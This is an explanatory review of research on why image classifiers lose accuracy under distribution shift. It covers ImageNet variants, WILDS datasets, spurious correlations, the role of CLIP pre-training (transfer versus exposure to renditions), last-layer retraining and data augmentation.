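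ObjectNet may be another example. Cohen-Wang and colleagues left it out because their method marked fewer than 50 of its images as in-support. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 18,574 images in ObjectNet and describes the shift as a change in camera location. If Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the same number, more than 99.7% of the photos are out-of-support by their method. That is about the same share as for sketches, although a photo of a chair from an odd angle is presumably less novel than a line drawing of one.

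Images with a low ratio can still occur in the reference distribution. Suppose one style of photo makes up 10% of ImageNet-V2 and 1% of ImageNet. Its ratio is 0.1, so it counts as out-of-support. But 1% of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images is about 12,800 photos, enough that a model trained on them hardly needs to extrapolate.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the ratio only compares the two sources. If a lens fault spoils one photo in a million in both sources, the spoiled photos have a ratio of 1 and count as in-support, even though the model would have trained on only about one of them.

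Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-V2 looks so much like ImageNet that poor extrapolation may not contribute much to the drop in accuracy. In that case, pre-training would have little to fix, even on the images marked out-of-support. Like the researchers who built ImageNet-V2, they suspect that harder images caused the drop. This agrees with the earlier finding that keeping only the easiest candidates restored almost all of the original accuracy.

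*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) uses trained models to give each image a confusion score. It reports that the shifted test sets it examined had more high-scoring images, which accounted for much of their accuracy drop. But an image can score highly either because it is ambiguous or because it has a spurious feature, such as a sea background that suggests a ship.

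The explanation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis about pre-training harder to test, because if pre-training doesn't help on out-of-support images, one can say that extrapolation wasn't the problem. An independent test would be to train a model on many more photos collected in the same way as ImageNet-V2. If that model did no better on ImageNet-V2 than one trained on the same number of extra ImageNet photos, inexperience with such photos would be an unlikely cause of the drop.

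### New hospitals, cameras and years

The WILDS benchmark defines shifts by records of where and when the data were collected, so separating old data from new doesn't require a classifier. Miller and colleagues tested models on three of its datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Reference data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue in a small piece of a slide | Several hospitals | A hospital absent from training |
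| iWildCam | Name the animal species in a photo, if any | One set of trail cameras | Cameras absent from training |
| FMoW | Classify satellite images | Images from before 2013 | Images from 2016 onwards |

Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and trail cameras vary in angle, lighting and background. Records of where each image was taken can confirm that the test images come from a new hospital or camera, but those images may still resemble the training images, since a new camera may face much the same sort of clearing as an old one.

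FMoW tests models on images taken later than their training images. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. A model can therefore score badly because it can't handle later images, or because it learned little about regions with few training images.

Accuracy losses on Camelyon17 varied widely between models. Among those with about 95% reference accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 95%.

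The successful models also had no training images from the new hospital, yet they classified about 95% of its slides correctly, so unusually hard slides can't account for the other models' 45-point losses. Those losses could still come from poor extrapolation or dataset bias. A model may be unable to classify tissue with an unfamiliar stain, or it may have learned that darker tissue usually means a tumour and then been tested on slides from a hospital that stains everything dark.

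Miller and colleagues investigated why similar models differed so much. The wide range remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, narrowed the range considerably but didn't eliminate it.

They also suspected that many test images are near-copies of one another because they come from the same slides. If every test image were the same picture, each model would score either 0% or 100%. The researchers imitated this with CIFAR-10 by building a test set from altered copies of a few photos, and shifted accuracy became more variable. Reducing the variety of the training set in the same way had a much smaller effect.

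Results on artificial shifts may not carry over to natural ones. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites WILDS, a collection of ten datasets, as evidence that methods that excel on synthetic tasks still have large performance drops on natural shifts.

### When better models do worse

Camelyon17 has no clear line relating reference accuracy to shifted accuracy, so effective robustness isn't useful there. The measure suits FMoW better than iWildCam. On FMoW, the fitted line had an *R*² of 0.984 for 162 models. On iWildCam, *R*² was 0.881 for 66 pre-trained models but only 0.536 for 63 models trained from scratch, which would normally be the baseline.

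Even a tight line can hide a group of images on which the trend runs the other way. Here are two invented models for a garden camera that takes 84% of its photos in colour and 16% in infrared:

| Model | Reference accuracy | Colour photos | Infrared photos | All photos from the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 80% | 70% | 40% | 65.2% |
| F | 90% | 85% | 30% | 76.2% |

Model F does better on the reference data and on its new task overall, but worse at night. Someone who sees only the first and last columns would conclude that improving reference accuracy improves everything.

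Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which shifted images each one classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of these images, of a given size, on which accuracy correlated as negatively as possible with reference accuracy. They used some of the models to choose the images and others to measure the correlation.

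One benchmark, Terra Incognita, has photos from trail cameras at four locations. The models were trained on three locations and tested on the fourth. The correlation was 0.89 across all the test photos, but −0.77 on 1,000 selected photos, about 16% of the total. The selected photos included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the photos left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

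The table shows the largest subset found in each benchmark with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The percentages follow from the reported counts.

| Benchmark | What changes | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| CivilComments | Groups mentioned in online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
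| VLCS | Photo collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the trail camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| PACS | Photos and art to sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

Salaudeen and colleagues interpret the reversals as a sign of spurious features, because a feature that raises reference accuracy seems to lower accuracy on these examples. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and the examples misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't produce a reversal. The finding also held when the models used to search for the examples had entirely different designs from those used to measure the correlations, although the correlations changed in strength.

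Labelling errors might instead explain the smaller subsets. If a photo of a dog is labelled "cat", a model that correctly answers "dog" is marked wrong, so better models tend to score lower on such photos. The near-zero correlation for the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because that group can also include many photos that every model gets wrong. Mislabelling could hardly affect 77% of the X-rays, but it might affect 6% of PACS. In the conference version of the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive trend "can be" an artifact of combining different examples; in the preprint, they write "is often".

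The infrared bobcat result could also be a case of poor extrapolation. If the training cameras took few infrared photos, a model could improve its reference accuracy by relying more on colour, then do worse when colour disappears. The negative correlation shows that relying more on colour hurts accuracy on these photos, but not whether colour misleads the model or is merely missing.

Another of their tests suggests that better models don't necessarily do worse on unfamiliar images. They used the lists of numbers that CLIP computes from each image to select the shifted images farthest from the reference images. Better models usually still did better on these. With ten images from PACS, for example, the correlation was 0.52. Sorting images by how unfamiliar they look, as the density ratio does, may therefore miss the ones on which better models do worse.

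### What the line says about the test

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive conditions under which a shift can be used to test whether models rely on spurious features. They show that when those conditions hold, there should not be a strong positive trend between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined show such a trend, so they argue that these benchmarks are poor tests of this reliance.

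Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose ImageNet shifts with a strong linear trend, because measuring effective robustness requires one. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right, those shifts are poorly suited to revealing spurious features, so the low effective robustness on the in-support images is weak evidence about whether pre-training helps with natural biases. The artificial tint shift is better evidence, because the researchers created the bias themselves.

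Label quality can also change the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), researchers gave wrong labels to some training images of coloured digits. With few wrong labels, models with higher reference accuracy also had higher shifted accuracy, but with many, they had lower shifted accuracy. This reversal happened only when the models were trained until they fitted even the wrong labels, and stopping earlier kept the trend positive. The researchers also produced a negative trend with satellite images from FMoW, the source of the WILDS dataset that showed a tight positive trend.

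*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines a shift in which the link between a record's source and its label changes, as when one hospital supplies most of the positive cases in training but not in use. Across five training runs, worst-group accuracy on the reference data didn't strongly predict worst-group accuracy after the shift. Five runs that differ only in random seed are weak evidence, since their reference scores may be too similar to reveal a trend. The strength of the shift predicted worst-group accuracy much better, and the relationship was roughly linear. The paper therefore recommends testing a model at several shift strengths and fitting a line to the results.

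### Predicting the loss without labels

Some methods are designed to estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled photos from a new source. Yu and colleagues tested ten of them, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts.

One of the methods uses the model's confidence to predict its accuracy at night. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of daytime photos. The team finds the confidence level that 95% of all the daytime photos exceed, then calculates the percentage of night photos that exceed it. If 80% do, the predicted accuracy at night is 80%.

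Predicting accuracy from confidence works when confidence falls along with accuracy. If the classifier confidently calls every infrared cat a dog, the predicted accuracy will be much too high. Labelling a random sample of the night photos avoids this problem. If 400 photos are labelled and the classifier gets 80% of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

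## Does broad pre-training teach a model to extrapolate?

Pre-trained models score above the trend on sketches and upside-down photos, for two possible reasons. One is transfer, in which pre-training gives a model features that still work in new conditions. The outline of a cat's ears, for example, can be as clear in a sketch as in a photo. The other is exposure, in which the pre-training data already contained the test conditions, so the model had trained on thousands of sketches before the test.

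The results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit both explanations because their reference distribution covers only the fine-tuning data. A sketch can therefore count as new even if the pre-training data included many sketches. Their theorem shows that the starting weights determine how a model handles unfamiliar inputs, but good starting weights could come from either transfer or exposure.

Their experiment on hair colour has the same ambiguity. They fine-tuned CLIP on 32 photos of women and an edited copy of each, with the hair changed from blond to another colour or the reverse, and then tested it on men. CLIP did better on men than the trend among models trained from scratch on such images would predict from its accuracy on women. It may have learned to recognize hair colour on anyone, or its web data may have included plenty of blond men.

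Whether the gains come from exposure or transfer matters for conditions that are rare even in pre-training data. If they come from exposure, a pre-trained model will handle night photos only if its pre-training data included some, and it may fail on pictures from a new type of thermal camera. If they come from transfer, it might handle both without having seen either.

### Removing drawings from the training data

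Researchers can test the exposure explanation by removing one kind of image from the pre-training data and training the model again. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) did this with renditions, the paper's term for sketches, paintings, cartoons and similar pictures.

Some of the same researchers had tried a weaker version in 2023. They removed images that closely resembled those in six test sets, and CLIP still did well on sketches. This did not establish transfer, because the training data still contained millions of other renditions. This is domain contamination, where the training data includes the same kind of images as a test set that is supposed to be new.

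For the newer experiment, the team started with LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images from the web. Removing near-duplicates left about 200 million, which they call LAION-200M. One annotator sorted 19,000 of these into natural images, renditions and ambiguous cases, mainly by texture. Natural images kept their fine texture, even with a watermark or a filter, while renditions had flat or simplified textures. Ambiguous cases included tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back. Two more annotators relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

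The researchers used 13,000 of these labels to train classifiers to sort the whole collection. To find natural images they fine-tuned a CLIP model, and to find renditions they used the density-ratio method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. They set the cut-offs so that 98% of the images selected from a validation set were correct. As a result, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images in the validation set and 35% of the renditions.

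The strict classifiers selected about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions from LAION-200M. The table shows the share of renditions in three training sets under the strict and ordinary cut-offs.

| Training set | Images | Renditions, strict | Renditions, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 199.7 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| The 2023 set, without near-copies of test images | 187.5 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |
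| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |

The strict figures are best read as minimums, because the strict classifiers miss many renditions. Even so, the 2023 set had about 12 million renditions. ImageNet has so few that they don't seem to matter. When the team filtered ImageNet in a similar way, new networks trained on what was left did about as well on renditions as networks trained on equally large samples of the original.

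The team then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of about 57 million images and tested them without fine-tuning. In this kind of test, CLIP compares an image with a written description of each class and picks the closest match. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. ImageNet-R is supposed to contain only renditions, but in a sample of 1,000 of its images, the team had found 22 natural images and 119 ambiguous ones.

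| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on the random sample. It was slightly more accurate on natural images, so the filtering didn't damage it in general. Replacing 16 million natural images with renditions lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point and raised it on renditions by 24 points.

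The model trained on natural images loses 21.9 points on renditions, and the model trained on the random sample recovers 21.8 of them, a recoverable share of 99%. Renditions therefore don't seem to be much harder than photos for a model trained on both. The comparison is rough because the two averages come from different test sets, and one of the photo sets, ImageNet-A, contains photos chosen because they fool classifiers.

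Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control which objects appeared in each training set, so the model trained on natural images may have failed on drawings of some objects because it had rarely seen those objects. This can't explain much of the loss, because the model did well on photo tests that cover many of the same classes. The filtered set also excludes ambiguous images, while the random sample contains many. But the two mixtures exclude them too, and models trained on those mixtures still score above 40% on renditions, so adding renditions is enough to restore the accuracy.

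### What the model could do without drawings

An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is at most 0.5% with 200 or more classes, but it is only about 45% of the accuracy achieved with the random sample. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore conclude that CLIP does generalize to renditions, but much less than people had assumed. CLIP's effective robustness on renditions was much closer to that of networks trained on ImageNet.

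Some of the remaining accuracy may still come from exposure. If 2% of the images in the filtered set were misclassified, as in the validation set, more than a million would not be clearly natural. Many would be borderline cases, but some could be drawings.

The team also found that transfer and exposure work together. They gradually added renditions to sets of natural images of different sizes. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. Natural images therefore seem to teach a model something useful about renditions, but it needs to see some renditions to use it well. Adding a few renditions also helped more than adding a much larger number of natural images.

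Applying the result to larger models also requires extrapolation. The penalty for leaving out renditions stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, so the researchers expect it to persist at larger scales. But their roughly 28 models all had one mid-sized design, and people now use models trained on billions of images. A flat trend up to 57 million images doesn't establish that the penalty stays the same at that scale.

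The experiment also did not test darkness. The filtered set presumably still contains night photos, since they are photos rather than drawings. A team could label several thousand photos as day or night, use those labels to filter night photos out of the training set, and train CLIP again. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of image if somebody can make a small labelled dataset, but they warn that some kinds will be difficult to define. Photos taken at dusk, for example, would be hard to label as day or night.

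Domain contamination also makes older test sets less useful. ImageNet Sketch tests extrapolation in a model trained only on ImageNet, but not in one trained on millions of drawings. Researchers have started to build replacements, such as *LAION-C* (2025), an out-of-distribution benchmark for vision models trained on web-scale data.

### Training on other styles of picture

Training only on photos does little to teach a model that a lion can be drawn in many ways. A model that has also seen paintings and clip art might cope better with sketches, even if it saw none in training. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, using CLIP models trained on smaller datasets whose styles they chose.

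They combined captioned photos with DomainNet, which has images of 345 classes of object in several styles. They picked 15 classes, including lion, penguin, axe and pizza, and tested the models on these in one style at a time. The models had to choose from all 345 classes.

The training sets differed in whether they included other styles and whether they included the test style. For example, when the test style was sketches, one set had sketches of the other 330 objects but no sketches of the 15 test objects. The researchers kept the datasets similar in size. The table shows average accuracy over three training runs.

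| Training images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photos and other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Photos, and other objects in the test style | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| Photos, other styles, and other objects in the test style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
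| The same, plus test objects in the test style | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

The second row is the best evidence for transfer. These models had no sketches in their DomainNet training images, yet adding other styles raised their accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%. That closed 43% of the gap to the last row, where training included sketches of the test objects. Adding other styles closed 44% of the gap for clip art, about a quarter for infographics and 8% for doodles, but didn't help with paintings.

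The gain depended on which styles the researchers added. Clip art and paintings greatly improved accuracy on sketches, whereas infographics and doodles did little or slightly reduced it. Sketches were the most helpful addition for clip art. This makes it harder to tell transfer from exposure, because a black-and-white piece of clip art may already be quite like a sketch.

Closing the rest of the gap took many pictures of the test objects in the test style, such as sketches of lions and penguins. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the number of pictures the researchers added, except for doodles.

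### When partial exposure does harm

In the table, adding other objects in the test style lowered accuracy in seven of the ten comparisons, though one would expect sketches of 330 other objects to help a model recognize a sketch of a lion. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that this partial exposure didn't help than that it hurt.

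Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If every sketch in training shows one of 330 objects, the model can learn that sketches always show one of those objects. It then names one of them even when the sketch shows something else, such as a lion. The team that photographed cats at night but never dogs had the same problem.

To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the training sketches with sketches of objects that were not among the 345 possible answers. Accuracy on the test sketches rose from 19.2% to 27.1% when the training data included no other styles, and from 28.1% to 36.9% when it did. The replacements came from a different collection, ImageNet Sketch, so they could have helped for other reasons. But when the researchers trained on both kinds of sketch and gradually removed the sketches of possible answers, accuracy kept improving, which fits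 their explanation.

A model that learns from captions might therefore get better at recognizing dogs at night if it trains on night photos of foxes and hedgehogs than if it trains on night photos of only cats. This is only a guess, because the experiment used drawings rather than night photos.

The result also depends on the other training data. With CC12M, a larger collection of web images, partial exposure was slightly better than none when the training set also included other styles (51.7% against 51.2% on sketches). Without the other styles, partial exposure was still worse (41.7% against 48.3%). CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art, which may weaken the shortcut.

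Training a model on doodles of some objects can fail to teach it to recognize doodles of others. A model trained on doodles of the other 330 objects got about 51% of new doodles of those objects right, but under 2% for the 15 test objects. Half of the training captions mentioned the style, which might have taught the model to treat doodles as a separate category. Removing these captions brought CLIP's final representations of doodles closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the test objects stayed below 2%.

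The researchers then looked for the neurons that most affected each answer. A doodle of a dog shared fewer of these neurons with other pictures of dogs than those pictures shared with one another. The model seems to process doodles separately, so what it learned about lions in other styles didn't help it recognize a lion in a doodle. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers didn't force the model to share neurons across styles and measure whether it improved.

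### Similar images in pre-training are a weak guide

If exposure were the whole explanation, a test image should be easy when the pre-training data contain something very similar. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* They fine-tuned pre-trained models on several types of image, such as sketches and product photos, and tested them on another type.

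For each test image, the researchers found its closest match in LAION-400M. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between *a* and *b*, the embeddings that CLIP computes from the two images:

similarity = (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Similarity to the closest training image predicted accuracy only weakly.

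They then compared each test image with its correct label instead of with the closest training image. CLIP also turns text into embeddings, so the same formula can measure how well a photo of a dog matches the words "a photo of a dog". They called this match alignment and measured it before fine-tuning. Alignment predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the closest training image did. Accuracy was close to zero for the worst-aligned images and nearly perfect for the best-aligned ones.

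As expected, alignment predicts accuracy, because CLIP uses this comparison to classify images. A well-aligned image is usually one that CLIP could already classify. The more informative result is that fine-tuning changed so little. All the methods tested did poorly on badly aligned images, including recent ones designed for unfamiliar types of image.

The result counts against a simple version of the exposure explanation, in which having similar pictures in the training data is enough. It doesn't show that the alignment came from transfer, and Teterwak and colleagues make no assumption about its source. They also tested only CLIP-type models.

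### Learning about animals from objects and fractals

The strongest case for transfer comes from identifying animals in trail-camera photos. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, pre-trained networks on different sets of images, fine-tuned them on about 130,000 photos from iWildCam, and tested them on photos from new cameras. Pre-training on ImageNet gives a large gain in effective robustness. The researchers changed one property of the pre-training data at a time to find out why.

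| Change to the pre-training data | Effective robustness after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Fewer images | Falls, but 25,000 images still give a clear gain |
| Only 5,000 images | About the same as with no pre-training |
| 5 broad labels instead of 1,000 specific ones | Falls, but still well above no pre-training |
| Objects only instead of animals only | About the same |
| Fewer subtypes within each class | About the same |
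| Fractals instead of photos | Much lower, but still above no pre-training |

Exposure to animals can't explain these results, because networks pre-trained only on ImageNet's inanimate objects identified animals as robustly as those pre-trained only on its animals. Some photos of objects also contain an animal, but only 1.1% of a labelled sample of 20,000 images had labels of both kinds. The networks pre-trained on animals scored slightly higher overall, so relevant images helped with the task without making the networks more robust to a new camera.

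The fractals are computer-generated patterns with no animals, cameras or landscapes, so any gain from pre-training on them must come from general visual features. That gain was much smaller than the gain from photos, which suggests that the pre-training images have to look roughly like the task's images. Pictures from Stable Diffusion, which generates realistic images from text, worked as well as photos when the researchers used 150,000 of them, but slightly less well than photos when they used a million.

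The number of images mattered most within the range tested, but the benefit doesn't grow indefinitely. CLIP models trained on 15 million to 400 million images were on the same trend line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, and more data moved them along the line but not above it.

These gains are less precise than they seem, because the iWildCam models trained from scratch don't form a tight line. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between objects and animals, which is directly between two groups of pre-trained networks.

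Two differences may explain why variety was essential in the experiment with drawings but made no difference here. Ramanujan and colleagues varied the kinds of thing in ordinary photos (more breeds of dog, for example), while Kempf and colleagues varied the style of the picture. The tests also differed. A photo from a new trail camera is still a photo, so features learned from other photos may be enough, whereas a line drawing lacks the colours and textures that those features often depend on.

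Night photos probably fall somewhere between these cases. A colour photo taken at dusk resembles a daytime photo in many ways, but a grey infrared picture lacks colour and many of the textures visible by day. The trail-camera results are encouraging for the garden camera's owner because iWildCam's photos also vary in lighting. However, that experiment tested a change of camera, and none of the experiments compared day with night.

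### Where pre-training doesn't help or does harm

Pre-training doesn't help with every new source of photos. Ramanujan and colleagues note that networks fine-tuned on FMoW, where the test images are satellite photos from later years, don't show the gain seen on iWildCam. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did find some effective robustness on FMoW with CLIP, but they measured accuracy in the region where the model did worst. CLIP dates from 2021, so its web data may include images from 2016 and 2017, the test years. A pre-training dataset can't contain images of events that happen after it is collected, which may be why Bommasani and colleagues (2021) list extrapolation across time among the problems that pre-training is unlikely to fix.

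Pre-training can make extrapolation worse. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Salman and colleagues (2022) in which a network was pre-trained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on the small photos of CIFAR-10. The network was highly sensitive to tennis balls, which are a class in ImageNet but not in CIFAR-10. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 wasn't particularly sensitive to them. If tennis balls appeared in the new photos, the pre-trained network would do worse.

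Fine-tuning can do little to correct a bad response to tennis balls if hardly any of the photos contain one, as with the weight on lighting in the logistic regression example. Pre-trained weights may be a better starting point than random ones on average but worse for a particular feature.

Fine-tuning can also undo some of the benefit of pre-training, as Kumar and colleagues argue and the two-layer example showed. Even if CLIP starts with features that work well for recognizing cats in the dark, fine-tuning on daytime photos may change how the final layer uses them and make the model worse at night.

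Models used without fine-tuning, or with only the final layer updated, are often more robust than fully fine-tuned ones, but they usually have lower reference accuracy. Andreassen and colleagues (2021) found that effective robustness was high midway through fine-tuning and then declined. Ramanujan and colleagues looked for this pattern on iWildCam and found no particular trend, so the decline may depend on the task.

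### Learning from rare counterexamples

According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, pre-training helps with extrapolation but not with dataset bias. Tu and colleagues (2020) seem to contradict this, because they found pre-trained language models can do better when a spurious feature stops predicting the label. They attribute this to the models generalizing better from the few training examples in which the feature is already misleading.

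Suppose a set of 10,000 photos of cats and dogs has only 10 that show an animal in its unusual setting, five of cats outdoors and five of dogs indoors. A model trained from scratch would have to learn what an outdoor cat looks like from five photos. A pre-trained model may already have good features for cats and lawns, so it can learn more from the same five photos. If the set contained no such counterexamples, training would do little to stop either model from treating lawns as evidence of dogs.

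Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept this result and interpret it as a form of extrapolation, as they did with the rare tint. They expect pre-training to help somewhat in such cases but not to remove the underlying bias.

The reply is reasonable, but like their explanation for ImageNet-V2, it makes their rule harder to disprove. One can always say that the counterexamples were rare enough for extrapolation to matter. The rule would be easier to test if it specified how rare the counterexamples have to be. Researchers could then fine-tune pre-trained models and models trained from scratch on the same photos, increase the number of counterexamples in steps, and see whether the advantage of pre-training disappears where the rule predicts.

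## What else reduces the loss?

Pre-training does not correct most dataset biases, so a team whose daytime-only photos are also biased needs to combine it with another method. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested one such combination on FMoW, the satellite images from WILDS.

### Retraining the last layer

The training images dated from 2002 to 2012 and the test images from 2016 and 2017, and the score was worst-group accuracy across regions.

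The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model to help with later images. For regions with few training images, they used deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. DFR takes a model trained in the usual way and retrains only its last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. The retraining gives every group equal weight, as with the balanced cats and dogs.

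Retraining only the last layer can be enough because a biased network often has useful features too. Suppose a cat-or-dog network computes one feature for ear shape and another for lawns, and its last layer takes a weighted sum of them. If the retraining photos show lawns equally often with cats and dogs, the last layer learns to ignore the lawn feature and rely on the ears. But DFR can't create features, so it won't help if nothing in the network responds to ears in an infrared picture.

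On FMoW, pre-training and DFR each gave some effective robustness, and combining them gave the most. For each remedy, the researchers also listed the test images that models trained from scratch often got wrong but the remedy corrected, averaging over 64 runs. The two lists had little overlap, and the combination corrected most of the images on either list.

Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gets 100 images wrong, pre-training corrects 30 of them and DFR corrects 20. If both remedies fixed the same failure, nearly all of DFR's 20 would be among the 30. If they were unrelated, both would correct about 6 of the same images by chance (30 × 20/100). A small overlap is therefore good evidence that the remedies do different things, but it doesn't show that one helps with later years and the other with neglected regions.

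DFR also had an advantage in this experiment because the researchers retrained the last layer on WILDS's out-of-distribution validation set, whose images come from outside the training years. Some of DFR's gain may come from adapting to newer images. Retraining on the same images without equalizing the regions would show how much. A team with photos from only one period couldn't use DFR in this way.

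The researchers ran a more controlled test on CIFAR-10. They gave 80% of the reference images a tint specific to their class and the rest a random tint. The shifted images all had random tints, plus a black border that no reference image had. The researchers used pre-training to address the border, and trained only on randomly tinted images to address the link between tint and class. Using both remedies gave the highest accuracy on the shifted images, but not the highest effective robustness. The sets of images that the two remedies corrected overlapped more than on FMoW, perhaps because every test image had both problems.

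### Sixty-four photos of women

Removing a bias from a large dataset can be expensive, but a pre-trained model may need only a small dataset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this in their hair-colour experiment on CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. A model that never labelled a man blond would misclassify every blond man and still be right about 98% of the men. The researchers therefore divided the photos into blond women, other women, blond men and other men, and reported worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model did worst.

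The 64 photos, all of women, gave CLIP high accuracy and high effective robustness, while the full biased dataset gave it very little effective robustness.

Half of the 64 photos were copies in which an image-editing model, InstructPix2Pix, had changed the hair colour. It sometimes changed skin tone and eye colour too, so the researchers kept only its changes to the hair. Each face then appeared once as blond and once as not blond. Exactly half of the people of any given age or hairstyle were blond in the photos, so age and hairstyle no longer predicted hair colour.

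Editing can introduce a bias of its own. If 24% of the 32 original women were blond, about three-quarters of the blond photos in the final set would be edited, and a model could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of blond hair. Starting with equal numbers of blond and other women would prevent this. The good results on real photos suggest this bias wasn't serious here.

Much of the benefit remains without editing. The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP on 64 unedited photos of women, half of them blond, and again got a robust and accurate model, although editing worked better. Sex can't predict hair colour in a set without men, so leaving men out was enough to remove the strongest bias.

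It also made photos of men an unfamiliar input, so the model still depended on its pre-training to handle them. Models trained from scratch on the edited photos were also robust, but they needed many more photos to approach the same accuracy.

The result depended on more than 64 photos. CLIP started with a last layer built from the words "blond" and "non-blond", so it could already attempt the task before training on any of the photos. Testing it at that point would show how much the 64 photos contributed. The researchers also chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 sets of 64 photos, so a team with only one set couldn't have chosen them this way.

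### Collecting photos from the new condition

The simplest remedy is to add examples of the new kind of input to the training data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that the easiest way to get a classifier for cartoons would be to label a small set of cartoons.

A small set can help a lot, as it did when a few hundred real night images supplemented the artificial ones used to train the pedestrian detectors. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a similar effect when they trained networks on a mixture of photos with motion blur and photos with impulse noise, which scatters bright pixels over the picture. The error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the photos in the mixture were noisy. The researchers think this is because networks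 can memorize rare training examples.

Real night photos vary more than one type of noise does, so training may require more examples. The night photos also need to include both cats and dogs, so that darkness doesn't become a spurious feature.

### Imitating the new condition

If the team can't collect new photos, it can crop the ones it has at random or change their colours, which is called data augmentation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as removing features. If the team turns some training photos of orange cats grey, the model is less likely to rely on orange fur, which would help with infrared pictures.

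The benefit of augmentation depends on what the altered photos look like. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of augmentation and tested them on photos with motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Geometric changes helped, unlike colour changes. The geometric augmentation sometimes overlaid shifted copies of a photo, which made it look blurred.

To measure this kind of similarity, they computed how an alteration *t* changes the features *h* that a trained network extracts from a photo *x*:

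*f*(*t*) = average over photos of [*h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*)].

They then sampled many alterations *a* from an augmentation method and found the one closest to the average effect of a test corruption *c*:

minimal sample distance = smallest value of |*f*(*a*) − average *f*(*c*)|.

The alteration closest to the corruption matters more than the average one. Suppose a corruption's effect is at 10 on a line. One method always produces alterations at 6, so its minimal sample distance is 4. Another produces alterations at 0 nine times out of ten and at 10 the rest of the time. Its average is 1, far from 10, but its minimal sample distance is 0, so training with it includes examples that match the corruption's effect.

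Mintun and colleagues calculated this distance for 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so combinations that were closer to a corruption usually handled it better. Brightness was one of the exceptions. The researchers suggest that their measure represents brightness poorly because it already varies a lot between photos. The measure may therefore be a poor way to choose an augmentation for night.

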